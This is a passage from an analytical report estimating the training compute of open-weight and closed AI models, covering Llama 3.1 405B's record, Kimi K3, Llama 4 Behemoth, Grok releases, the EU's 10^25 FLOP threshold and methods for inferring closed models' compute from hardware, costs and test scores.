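best number of tokens = *A* × *C*^0.53

where *A* is a constant fitted to the same data. The exponent is slightly above one half, so as the budget grows, the number of tokens should grow slightly faster than the number of parameters. Extended to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the formula suggested a model of 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens.

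That was an extrapolation to a budget 3,800 times the largest one tested. However, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* notes that the curves became flatter around their lowest points as budgets grew, so a model slightly off the best size would perform almost as well. Meta chose 405 billion parameters and trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens, as many as its budget allowed at that size.

Meta used its scaling-law fits to decide how to divide compute between parameters and training text, but not how much compute to use. The budget for Llama 3.1 405B was almost 50 times what Meta had used for Llama 2 70B a year earlier. Meta chose a dense model over a mixture-of-experts model because it expected training to be more stable.

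Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 H100s in a cluster of about 24,000. The model card *Llama 3.1 8B*, which covers the whole family, puts the 405B model's total at 30.84 million chip-hours. If all 16,384 chips had worked throughout, the run would have lasted 78 days. It probably took longer, since the paper also reports the training speed on half as many chips.

Keeping so many chips working together was difficult because one chip's failure could force the whole job to restart. Over 54 days, Meta recorded 466 interruptions. It attributed about 78% of the 419 unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Training speed also varied by 1% to 2% over the day as midday heat slowed the chips. Software handled nearly all of the restarts, and Meta still spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training.

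Late in pre-training, Meta lengthened the passages in six steps to 128,000 tokens, using about 800 billion tokens. The paper's overview could mean that these are additional to the 15.6 trillion, in which case the rule gives a total of 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 3.8 × 10^25.

Meta followed pre-training with six rounds of further training on example answers and on people's preferences between pairs of answers. It released both the pre-trained and the final versions. In *Introducing Llama 3.1*, Willison quoted Meta's description of the 405B version as "the first frontier-level open source AI model".

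### Checking Meta's figure against its hardware

Meta's chip-hours allow a better check than Nvidia's step times, because they record how long the chips were in use, whatever the model theoretically required. At the H100's peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, 30.84 million hours would give 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Meta reported utilisation of 38% to 43%, depending on the number of chips and the length of the passages:

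30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion FLOP per second × 0.38 to 0.43 = 4.2 to 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 10% to 24% more than the 3.8 × 10^25 that Meta states. Part of the difference is the compute used by attention, which the simple rule leaves out. In a guide to testing its hardware with this model, Nvidia counts 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP for each passage of 8,192 tokens. That comes to 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP over 15.6 trillion tokens, which is 9% more than the simple rule gives and close to the 4.06 × 10^25 that Erben and colleagues calculated.

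The rest could be idle time. If the chip-hours include periods when training had stopped, up to 10% of them produced nothing useful. At 41% utilisation, the usual figure for 16,384 chips, removing 10% of the hours leaves 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

Meta's figure therefore seems to be too low, by less than 10%. If closed compute grows fivefold a year, an error of that size changes a calculated lag by less than a month.

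### The open record without Meta

Leaving out Meta's models shows how much the narrowing depended on one company's decision to publish its weights. The table compares the open-weight compute record with GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A ratio below 1 means the largest open-weight run was bigger than GPT-4's. Grok-1 is absent because its compute is unknown.

| Date | Largest open-weight run | GPT-4 ÷ open record | Largest without Meta | GPT-4 ÷ open record without Meta |
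|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Falcon-180B | 5.6 | Falcon-180B | 5.6 |
| April 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 3.3 | Falcon-180B | 5.6 |
| June 2024 | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.1 | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.1 |
| End of July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.55 | Mistral Large 2 | 0.99 |

Open-weight models would have come close to GPT-4's training compute in the summer of 2024 even if Meta had released nothing, because Nvidia's run closed most of the gap between Falcon-180B and GPT-4. A month later, Meta's release of Llama 3.1 405B roughly doubled the open-weight record. The new record was clearly above the central estimate for GPT-4 but below the top of that estimate's 90% interval, 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

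Whether another developer would have passed GPT-4 that July depends on the training compute of Mistral Large 2, and the estimate for that model is little better than a guess. The French company Mistral AI published the parameter count, 123 billion, but not the number of training tokens. Epoch AI's table *Compute-intensive models* estimates 2.13 × 10^25 FLOP from the chips Mistral may have used, the likely increase in compute over the company's previous large model, and a test score. Epoch AI estimated the previous model's compute at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP from a reported training cost of less than €20 million, assuming a price of €1.90 per chip-hour and 30% utilisation.

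The compute estimate for Mistral Large 2 implies that the model trained on about 29 trillion tokens, nearly twice Llama 3.1 405B's 15.6 trillion. With 15.6 trillion tokens, Mistral Large 2 would have taken 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, less than Nemotron-4 340B. Epoch AI labels the estimate "Likely", so it could be wrong by a factor of ten. Nemotron-4 340B is therefore the safer choice for the largest open-weight run outside Meta.

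The choice changes the matched-compute lag at the end of July 2024 by more than seven months. With Nemotron-4 340B as the record, the first closed model to match it is GPT-4, and the lag is 16 months. With Mistral Large 2 as the record, the lag is under 9 months. Its estimated compute is 1% above GPT-4's, so the first match is GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023 with an estimated 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimates for Mistral Large 2 and GPT-4 are both very uncertain. For comparison, the lag was about 7.5 months when Llama 3.1 405B came out.

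The comparison assumes that Nvidia and Mistral would have trained and released the same models if Meta had kept its weights private. They might not have, since both companies were competing with Meta for the same users. Nvidia's report compares its model with Llama 3 70B, and Mistral released Large 2 the day after Llama 3.1.

### Compute outside the final run

When a developer publishes both parameter and token counts, the estimates above usually agree to within about 25%, though Llama 3 70B is the exception. This is precise enough to rank the open-weight runs, except for Grok-1 and Mistral Large 2. The estimates are much less informative about the total cost of developing a model.

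Few developers report compute used outside the final run, but Meta did for its first Llama models. *LLaMA* (2023) estimates that developing them took 2,048 A100s about five months. That is roughly 7.5 million chip-hours, more than twice what Meta later reported for pre-training the entire Llama 2 family.

*A Full Accounting of Models' GPU Use* gives a more detailed account of Olmo 3, a family of open-weight models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Jacob Morrison, Noah A. Smith and Emma Strubell tracked the chips used throughout its development. They found that experiments took 82% of the chip-hours spent on training and the final runs took 18%. By that measure, the total was more than five times the compute of the final runs.

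The multiple is probably smaller for a model like Llama 3.1 405B, since developers can experiment on much smaller models than the one they intend to release. None of the runs behind Meta's scaling-law fits used more than 10^22 FLOP, or about 0.03% of the final run's compute. But Meta hasn't published the total compute used in its experiments, so nobody outside the company can calculate the multiple.

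The compute figures also omit post-training, which probably added little for Llama 3.1 405B. Meta's model card mentions more than 25 million synthetic examples for this stage, and its paper gives an average length of 846 tokens per example. One pass through 25 million such examples would take about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, and six passes, one for each round of post-training, would add less than 1% to the pre-training compute. Meta also had the model write between 10 and 30 candidate answers to many prompts and kept the best. Doing this for every example would have added only about another 0.5%.

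## Open-weight training runs after Llama 3.1 405B

No open-weight model released since July 2024 is known to have taken more compute to train than Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Several of the best-known releases took about a tenth as much. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is the most likely exception, but it probably took less compute too. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth and xAI's Grok 3 would have exceeded Llama 3.1 405B if the companies had published their weights. Elon Musk has twice promised to release Grok 3's weights.

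Active parameter and training token counts are public for the models in the following table, so their training compute can be calculated as six operations per active parameter per token.

| Model | Weights released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of Llama 3.1 405B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | September 2024 | 72 billion | 72 billion | about 18 trillion | 7.9 × 10^24 | 21% |
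| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 9% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 235 billion | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | 13% |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | July 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 8% |

Qwen2.5-72B was the largest and earliest of these runs, and the only one to produce a dense model. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 each took less compute than Falcon-180B, whose training used 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP in 2023.

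The token count for Qwen3 comes from *Limite 1B* (2026), a paper that describes a small language model and compares its training compute with that of other models. The paper assumes the same 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3's successor, Qwen3.5, and marks larger totals as possible but unverified. Compute estimates for the newest Qwen models are therefore partly guesses, even where the parameter counts are exact.

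Developers can also train an existing model further instead of starting over. Moonshot followed K2 in January 2026 with K2.5, which *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes as learning from text and images together during pre-training. AgentWiki puts K2.5's training data at 15 trillion tokens. If Moonshot made K2.5 by training K2 on these additional tokens, the two stages together took about 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP, still less than Qwen2.5-72B took.

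If a model's total included compute from earlier training stages, training Llama 3.1 405B a little further could set a new open-weight record, slightly above 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Such a record would mean little, and Epoch AI does not list these variants separately from the original.

### How a model can grow while its training run shrinks

Kimi K2 has 54% more total parameters than DeepSeek-V3 but took about 8% less compute to train, because it uses fewer parameters for each token. K2 has 384 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and DeepSeek-V3 has 256, but both models use only eight of them per token. *Kimi K2* lists 32.6 billion active parameters for K2 and 37 billion for DeepSeek-V3. K2's training data was only 5% larger, too little to offset that difference.

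In a mixture-of-experts layer, each expert is a small stack of weight matrices. The layer's router scores every expert for the incoming token and selects the few with the highest scores. The rest add nothing to the compute for that token, however many there are.

Kimi K3's published dimensions show how far mixture-of-experts layers separate a model's size from its compute. K3 has 92 such layers, each with 896 experts for the router to choose from. Each expert has three matrices of 3,584 by 3,072 numbers, or about 33 million parameters.

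- All the experts: 896 × 92 × 33 million = 2.72 trillion parameters, or 98% of the model.
- The 16 experts per layer that run for one token: 16 × 92 × 33 million = 49 billion parameters.

Another 56 billion or so parameters run for every token regardless of routing, including the attention layers and two "shared" experts per layer. Added to the 49 billion, they give the 104 billion active parameters that Moonshot reports.

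*How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* explains that a model's capacity grows with its total number of experts, while its compute per token grows only with the number selected. If Moonshot had doubled the number of experts in each layer of K3 and still run 16 per token, the model would have had about 5.5 trillion parameters. Its training compute per token would hardly have changed, because the only extra work would have been scoring more experts.

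Extra experts are useful because they can specialise. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) reports that in Moonshot's experiments for K2, a larger pool of experts made the model better at predicting text for the same training compute. A developer short of compute therefore has good reason to add parameters that most tokens never use.

The extra experts still make training harder in ways that a FLOP count leaves out. The chips have to store every expert and send each token to the chips that hold its selected experts. Each expert also learns only from the tokens it receives, on average one in 56 for K3. If the router sends too many tokens to a few experts early on, those experts improve faster and receive still more tokens, while others stop learning. The overloaded experts also slow the whole run, because the other chips must wait for the busiest one. K3 adjusts the router's scores after every batch to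 even out the load, and it halves the width of the data sent to the experts to reduce traffic between chips.

The open-weight model with the most parameters is therefore not necessarily the one trained with the most compute. Moonshot AI wrote in its announcement post, *Kimi K3* (2026), that its models had been the largest open ones for nine of the previous twelve months. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) also calls K3 the largest open-weight release. Both statements refer to total parameters, not training compute.

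### Whether Kimi K3 broke the record

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model card, lists the numbers of layers, experts and active parameters, but not the number of training tokens. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, a longer list of specifications drawn partly from the model's configuration file, has no token count either. The rule can still be turned around to find how many tokens a model would need to pass a given amount of compute:

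tokens needed = compute ÷ (6 × active parameters)

The next table applies this to K3 and four other open-weight models whose active parameters are known. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of models unrelated to Kimi K2, and the table includes the largest one.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens needed to pass 10^25 FLOP | Tokens needed to pass Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 104.2 billion | 16 trillion | 61 trillion |
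| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion | 34 trillion | 129 trillion |
| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | 23.6 billion | 71 trillion | 268 trillion |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17 billion | 98 trillion | 373 trillion |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 5.1 billion | 327 trillion | 1,242 trillion |

Few developers have reported training on more tokens than Qwen3's 36 trillion. A model trained on that many would need about 176 billion active parameters to exceed Llama 3.1 405B's training compute, and all the models in the table have far fewer. DeepSeek V4 Pro would need 3.6 times as many tokens as Qwen3 to exceed it, so it very probably did not, and the last three models certainly did not.

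K3 is harder to rule out because it would need only 1.7 times as many tokens as Qwen3 to match Llama 3.1 405B's record training compute. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* gave an early estimate of 50 billion active parameters, which would have required an implausibly large 127 trillion tokens. Moonshot's own figure of 104 billion active parameters halved that requirement.

How likely K3 is to have passed the record depends on what one assumes about its training data:

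| Assumption about K3's training data | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| As many tokens as Kimi K2 | 15.5 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| As many tokens as Qwen3 | 36 trillion | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| As many tokens per active parameter as Kimi K2 | 50 trillion | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| Tokens per active parameter 3.1 times Kimi K2's | 154 trillion | 9.6 × 10^25 |

The last row extends a trend that Epoch AI reported in August 2025. Training tokens per active parameter in open-weight language models had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. If the trend had continued over the year between K2 and K3, K3 would have broken the record easily.

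The trend in tokens per active parameter probably shouldn't be extrapolated to K3, because much of the increase came from shrinking the number of active parameters. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 39 tokens per active parameter and Kimi K2 on 475, a twelvefold increase, although both used almost the same amount of text. Moonshot then more than tripled the number of active parameters from K2 to K3. Matching K2's ratio would have required 50 trillion tokens, and continuing the trend would have required more than four times as much text as Qwen3 used.

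The third row is more plausible, since scaling experiments such as Meta's suggest that tokens and parameters should grow at roughly the same rate as training compute increases. But Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* reports that Moonshot worked out the ratio of tokens to parameters again for K3 after changing the model's design, so it may differ from K2's. A ratio only 23% higher than K2's would have been enough to break the record.

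K3's compute per token rises with passage length because about a quarter of its attention layers compare each token with all earlier ones. Based on the dimensions on the model card and in the configuration file, these comparisons add about 3% to the compute for 8,000-token passages and about 23% for 64,000-token passages. For million-token passages, they take nearly four times as much compute as the active parameters do. According to Neurohive, Moonshot started with 8,000-token passages and kept the longest ones to a small share of the total budget. Including attention also raises Llama 3.1 405B's total by about 7%, so the threshold of 61 trillion tokens remains a reasonable guide.

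Post-training could matter more. Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes, isolated virtual computers in which K3 practised and took tests, during the model's training and evaluation. Suppose that K3 wrote 100,000 tokens in each sandbox and then trained on them once. Writing a token takes two operations per active parameter and training on it takes six, so this would take about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than the whole pre-training run of Kimi K2. K3 would then have needed about 54 trillion pre-training tokens, instead of 61 trillion, to pass Llama 3.1 405B in training compute. The 100,000 tokens are only an illustration, but post-training on this scale would be a meaningful share of the total, whereas it was negligible for Llama 3.1 405B.

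K3's training compute was most likely between 1 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which would make it one of the largest open-weight runs, though probably not the largest. There is similar uncertainty about Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released in November 2026. If Moonshot trained it from K3, the two stages together could have passed 61 trillion tokens even if K3 alone did not. Amazon's open-weight Ergo is also unresolved, since the test requires both its active parameters and its training tokens.

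### Moonshot's case for larger pre-training runs

Moonshot's technical report on K3, as summarised in *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, argues that developers of open models had neglected pre-training. A developer can use compute before deployment, for a larger model and more data, or afterwards, for longer reasoning and agents that work for hours. The report also puts reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, in the second group. Over the previous two years, open developers had advanced quickly in the second group while most of their models stayed at around a trillion parameters. Moonshot argues that if they kept improving the post-training of similarly sized base models, their models would become more alike and fall further behind the best closed ones.

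The case looks stronger when measured by training compute than by parameters. Open models had grown from 405 billion total parameters in Llama 3.1 to more than a trillion in Kimi K2. But K2 used less training compute than Llama, and slightly less than DeepSeek-V3, which had come out seven months before. Moonshot's criticism therefore applied to K2, its own earlier model, as much as to anyone else's.

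The main change from K2 to K3 was a 3.2-fold increase in active parameters, the number used for each token. Even on the same amount of text, training K3 would have taken 3.2 times the compute. For V4, DeepSeek instead redesigned attention and the training recipe to process passages of a million tokens more efficiently. V4 Pro has fewer than half as many active parameters as K3.

Moonshot also reported that K2's design and training methods needed about 2.5 times as much compute as K3's to reach the same error on held-out text. If K3's run took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, for example, K2's methods would have needed about 5 × 10^25 FLOP to match it, more than Llama 3.1 405B used. A run can therefore use less compute than the record-holder and still produce a better model, which is one reason developers have had less need to break the compute record.

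The results are consistent with Moonshot's argument but don't prove it. K3 scored 57.1 on an index of test results kept by the testing company Artificial Analysis, against 51.1 for the next-best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and 59.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the leading closed model at the time. But K3 differed from its open rivals in architecture, data and post-training as well as scale, so these scores don't show how much the extra compute contributed.

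The prediction that open models would fall further behind has only weak support. Before K3, Epoch AI's measured average lag in ability had grown by only a month, even though the largest open-weight runs with known compute had for a time been far smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. Post-training and more efficient methods seem to have made up for much of the missing pre-training compute, at least on the tests in the index.

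### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta came closer than any other developer to breaking its own record. In April 2025 it released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a much larger one called Behemoth. Lockwood, in *Llama 4*, gives Behemoth 2 trillion total parameters and 288 billion active ones, and reports that Meta trained it on 32,000 chips with more than 30 trillion tokens. The rule gives

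6 × 288 billion × 30 trillion = 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP

which is also Epoch AI's estimate. Behemoth would have passed Llama 3.1 405B after 22 trillion tokens, less than three-quarters of the way through its training.

Epoch AI called its figure preliminary because Meta had not finished the run. When Meta announced Llama 4, Ahmad Al-Dahle, its head of generative AI, wrote that Behemoth was "still training" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta had enough hardware to finish the run. If the 32,000 chips were H100s working at 40% of their peak speed, they could have performed 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP in about seven weeks.

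Meta then postponed the release. According to Analytics India Magazine, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's engineers and researchers worried that Behemoth would not live up to the company's public statements about it. After Meta set up a new "superintelligence" laboratory in the summer of 2025, the teams working on the model stopped testing it. Lockwood concluded that Meta had abandoned Behemoth because it performed poorly. Codersera's *Why Llama 4 is a disaster* found that Meta had neither released the model nor announced a release date by April 2026.

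By then Meta had also changed its strategy. Its first new model in a year, Muse Spark, was closed. *Life After Llama* describes it as a turn away from the company's open-weight approach. Meta has not released Behemoth, so it belongs in neither the open record nor the closed one.

Some of Behemoth's compute may still have benefited open models, because Meta intended the model as a "teacher" for smaller ones, through distillation. The rule of six counts only the operations used to train the smaller model itself, so it would miss any compute spent on training or running the teacher.

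The downloadable Llama 4 models used much less training compute than Llama 3.1 405B. Maverick has 400 billion parameters and Scout 109 billion, but each uses only 17 billion per token, about a twenty-fourth of what Llama 3.1 405B uses. After Llama 4's release, Llama 3.1 405B still held the record for training compute among open-weight models because Meta had decided, within about a year, to make its open models sparse and then to keep its largest model private.

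### Grok models released late

xAI has published the weights of its older models after replacing them with newer ones. In August 2025 it released Grok-2, about a year after people could first use it. Çıtak (2025), in *xAI open sources Grok 2.5 model on Hugging Face*, and other journalists used Musk's name for the model, Grok 2.5, although the download is called Grok 2. The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* notes that the licence forbids using it to train other large AI models. That is a serious restriction, but Grok-2 still counts as an open-weight model.

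Epoch AI estimates Grok-2's training compute at 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP, based on xAI's hardware, the length of the run and public statements by the company and Musk. This is 21% below Llama 3.1 405B's total. Grok-2 would hold the open-weight record if its actual compute were more than 27% above the estimate, and estimates of this kind can easily be wrong by more than that.

The released weights suggest that the estimate of 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP is more likely too high than too low. Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months* reports 268 billion total parameters and eight experts. Grok-1, xAI's earlier mixture-of-experts model, used a quarter of its parameters for each token. If Grok-2 does the same, it has 67 billion active parameters and would have needed 75 trillion training tokens to reach the estimate. If it uses half of them, it would have needed 37 trillion,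 slightly more than Qwen3 used. Either would be a very large amount of text for a 2024 model. xAI might have used that much, perhaps by training on the same text several times, but a smaller run seems more likely, so Grok-2 probably did not use more training compute than Llama 3.1 405B.

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 was trained with 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, twelve times the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B. The estimate is based mainly on hardware and public statements, but even if it were ten times too high, an open release of Grok 3 would set a new record for open-weight training compute.

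When xAI released Grok-2's weights, Musk said that Grok 3's would follow in about six months. *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (TechBriefly, 2026) reported that in February 2026 Musk answered "Yes" when asked whether the company would open Grok 3. The article described his answer as fulfilling the earlier pledge, but it was a second promise, and neither is evidence that anyone could download the model.

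Some indirect evidence suggests that xAI had still not released Grok 3's weights by July 2026. That month, Moonshot called K3 the world's first open model in the 3-trillion-parameter class. Musk has said Grok 3 has about 3 trillion parameters, so if he was right and its weights were already public, Moonshot's claim would have been false and easy for rivals to disprove. This evidence is weaker for the months since then. Grok 3 therefore counts as closed unless a dated release of its weights turns up, and Llama 3.1 405B's record depends on that classification.

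Late releases like these could suddenly raise the open-weight compute record without any new training. If xAI released Grok 3's weights, the record would rise twelvefold, even though the model was trained before its launch in February 2025. The increase would reflect xAI's delay in publishing the weights and give little indication of what other open developers could afford to train.

### Open-weight runs above the EU threshold

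The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, about a quarter of Llama 3.1 405B's compute, and more open-weight models reach it. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a developer must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it has done so. The developer can then argue that its model does not pose the kind of risk the rules are meant to address.

| Model | Weights released | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
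|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 1.8 × 10^25 | yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | yes |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 2.1 × 10^25, a rough estimate | probably |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 7.9 × 10^24 | no |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | no |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | April 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | no |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10^24 | no |
| Grok-2 | August 2025 | 3.0 × 10^25, perhaps too high | probably |
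| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | above 10^25 with more than 34 trillion tokens | uncertain |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | above 10^25 with more than 16 trillion tokens | very probably |

Grok-2 probably exceeds the threshold even if Epoch AI's estimate is too high. If half its parameters are active, it would have reached the threshold with about 12 trillion training tokens, fewer than Llama 3.1 405B's 15.6 trillion. If only a quarter are active, it would have needed 25 trillion, and it is less certain that a model of its age was trained on that many.

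Kimi K3 would exceed 10^25 FLOP if it were trained on barely more text than K2. Pre-training it on 15.5 trillion tokens would take 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP by the simple rule, and attention and post-training would probably add the remaining 3%. DeepSeek V4 Pro is less certain to exceed the threshold, since it would need nearly as many tokens as Qwen3.

Whether a model this close to the threshold exceeds it can depend on how the developer estimates compute. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on adapting existing AI models for national use, applies both methods in the EU's guidance, the hardware-based estimate and the rule of six, to its own mixture-of-experts models. The hardware-based estimate for the larger Thomson model used a utilisation figure based on measurements from training a smaller one, and was 2.2 times as high as it would have been with an assumed utilisation of 30%.

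The difference did not matter for Thomson, whose training took only 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, but it could for a model such as DeepSeek V4 Pro. The same correction would raise a chip-based estimate of 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which assumes 30% utilisation, to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, moving the model above the threshold.

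## Estimates of the compute used for closed models

Training compute can be estimated as six operations per active parameter per token, but few developers of closed models publish the parameter and token counts this requires. Inflection AI stated the training compute of Inflection-2 directly, and Epoch AI was able to apply the rule to ByteDance's Doubao-pro, which gave 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. For the leading models of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, outsiders have had to estimate compute from the chips a company used, its remarks about clusters or costs, or its models' test scores. A good estimate of this kind may be off by a factor of two, and a poor one by a factor of ten or more.

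Most of the published figures come from Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The list dates from mid-2025, so it includes Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 but not OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out that August. Eight of its 33 models have no numerical estimate. The table shows the closed models most relevant to the lag and adds Grok 4 from a later Epoch AI summary.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Main evidence | Label on the list |
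|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | hardware and training time | low-precision |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | hardware and test scores | low-precision |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 1.6 × 10^25 | test scores | low-precision |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | test scores | low-precision |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 | test scores | low-precision |
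| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | statements about the cluster | high-precision |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 | a remark about cost | low-precision |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | test scores | low-precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | comparison with other models | speculative |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | not given in the summary | not on the list |

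In its main database, Epoch AI labels compute estimates "Confident" (accurate within a factor of 3), "Likely" (within 10) or "Speculative" (within 30). A factor of 30 equals about 25 months of growth in closed models' training compute, if that compute grows fivefold a year. The labels on the list seem to correspond to these, since Mistral Large 2 is "low-precision" on the list and "Likely" in the database.

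The margins are rough and often wider than the evidence for a particular model suggests. For Claude Opus 4, a factor of 30 either way would give a range of 5 × 10^24 to 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP, but Epoch AI's note on that model gives a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

### Chips, time and utilisation

The most direct method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the utilisation. For GPT-4, the inputs are available only from leaks. According to those that SemiAnalysis summarised in 2023, OpenAI trained the model on about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days, at a utilisation of 32% to 36%. With the middle of each range, the calculation is

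25,000 chips × 312 trillion FLOP per second × 8.2 million seconds × 0.34 = 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

which is close to Epoch AI's 2.1 × 10^25. The ends of the leaked ranges give 1.9 and 2.4 × 10^25. That span is much narrower than Epoch AI's interval, which extends up to 4.4 × 10^25, because it assumes that the leak was accurate. An error in any input passes straight through to the result, so if OpenAI had used twice as many chips for the same time, the total would double.

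Google disclosed less about Gemini 1.0 Ultra. It said it trained the model on its own TPUv4 chips, in groups of 4,096 spread over several data centres, but not how many groups it used or for how long. One group running for 100 days at 40% of its peak speed would do about 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, so the estimate of 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP corresponds to about 13 such groups. Because so much was unknown, Epoch AI also drew on the model's test scores.

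### Statements about clusters

xAI and Elon Musk talked more openly about hardware than most of their competitors. The company's data centre in Memphis opened in 2024 with 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, these would take about 135 days to do the 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 3.

The least certain parts of the estimate are how much of the cluster was used to train the model and for how long. A company can run other jobs on the same chips, or add chips partway through training. If xAI had used only half of the assumed chip-hours, training Grok 3 would have taken 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, still six times as much as Llama 3.1 405B.

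Estimates labeled "high-precision" may still be inaccurate. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-2 has the same label and came from the same kind of evidence, but the weights xAI later released suggest that the training run was probably smaller than Epoch AI thought.

Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known training run, used about 9% more compute than Grok 3 on these estimates, a difference far smaller than the likely error in either figure. A closed model without an estimate can't be listed as the largest, however much compute it used.

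When a company doesn't describe a training run, estimating the run's compute from the size of the company's cluster can give a large overestimate. In late 2024 Anthropic announced that a new Amazon cluster would have more than five times the computing power it had used for its leading models. Outsiders estimated that the new cluster was equivalent to 250,000 H100s, which implied about 50,000 for the old one. Over two to four months at 40% utilisation, 50,000 H100s would do 1 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. But according to Anthropic, training Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model it released in February 2025, took less than that. Anthropic may have divided the cluster among several jobs, or used much of it for a model it never released.

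### Remarks about cost

Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who had written about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that the model "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. It added that future models would be much bigger. Willison (2025) quoted Mollick's correction, which reported these statements.

A cost becomes a compute estimate once there is a price for chip time:

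training compute = (cost ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 seconds × peak speed × utilisation

If an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% utilisation, $10 million buys 5 million chip-hours, or about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. A $20 million budget would buy 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and a $50 million budget would buy 3.6 × 10^25.

Epoch AI concluded from the remark that training took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. Its point estimate, 3.4 × 10^25, is roughly the midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale. The range is wide partly because "a few tens of millions" could mean $20 million or $60 million, and because the price of the compute is unknown. Anthropic also uses chips designed by Amazon and Google, which it may get for much less than $2 per H100-equivalent hour. It is unclear whether the company included failed runs or post-training in the cost.

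The other half of the remark is more useful because it gives an upper limit of 10^26 FLOP for the run without any assumption about prices. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had similarly said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". He also said that no larger or more expensive model was involved in its training, which rules out distillation from such a model.

### Imputing compute from test scores

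For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Epoch AI's 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP comes from the model's test scores. More training compute generally produces higher scores, so the relationship can be run backwards. Epoch AI did this in four steps:

1. It collected scores on standard tests, such as the general-knowledge test MMLU and the graduate-level science test GPQA, for models with known compute and for those it wanted to estimate.
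2. For each test, it fitted a curve of score against training compute, using only the models with known compute.
3. It read off the compute at which each curve reached the closed model's score.
4. It took the median of these readings over all available tests.

The curves are sigmoids, which have the shape of a stretched S. Scores rise slowly at first, then steeply, and then level off as a test runs out of questions that models still get wrong. A simple version is

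score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*k*(log10 *C* − *m*)))

where *C* is training compute, *m* is the point on the logarithmic scale at which models get half the answers right, and *k* is the steepness.

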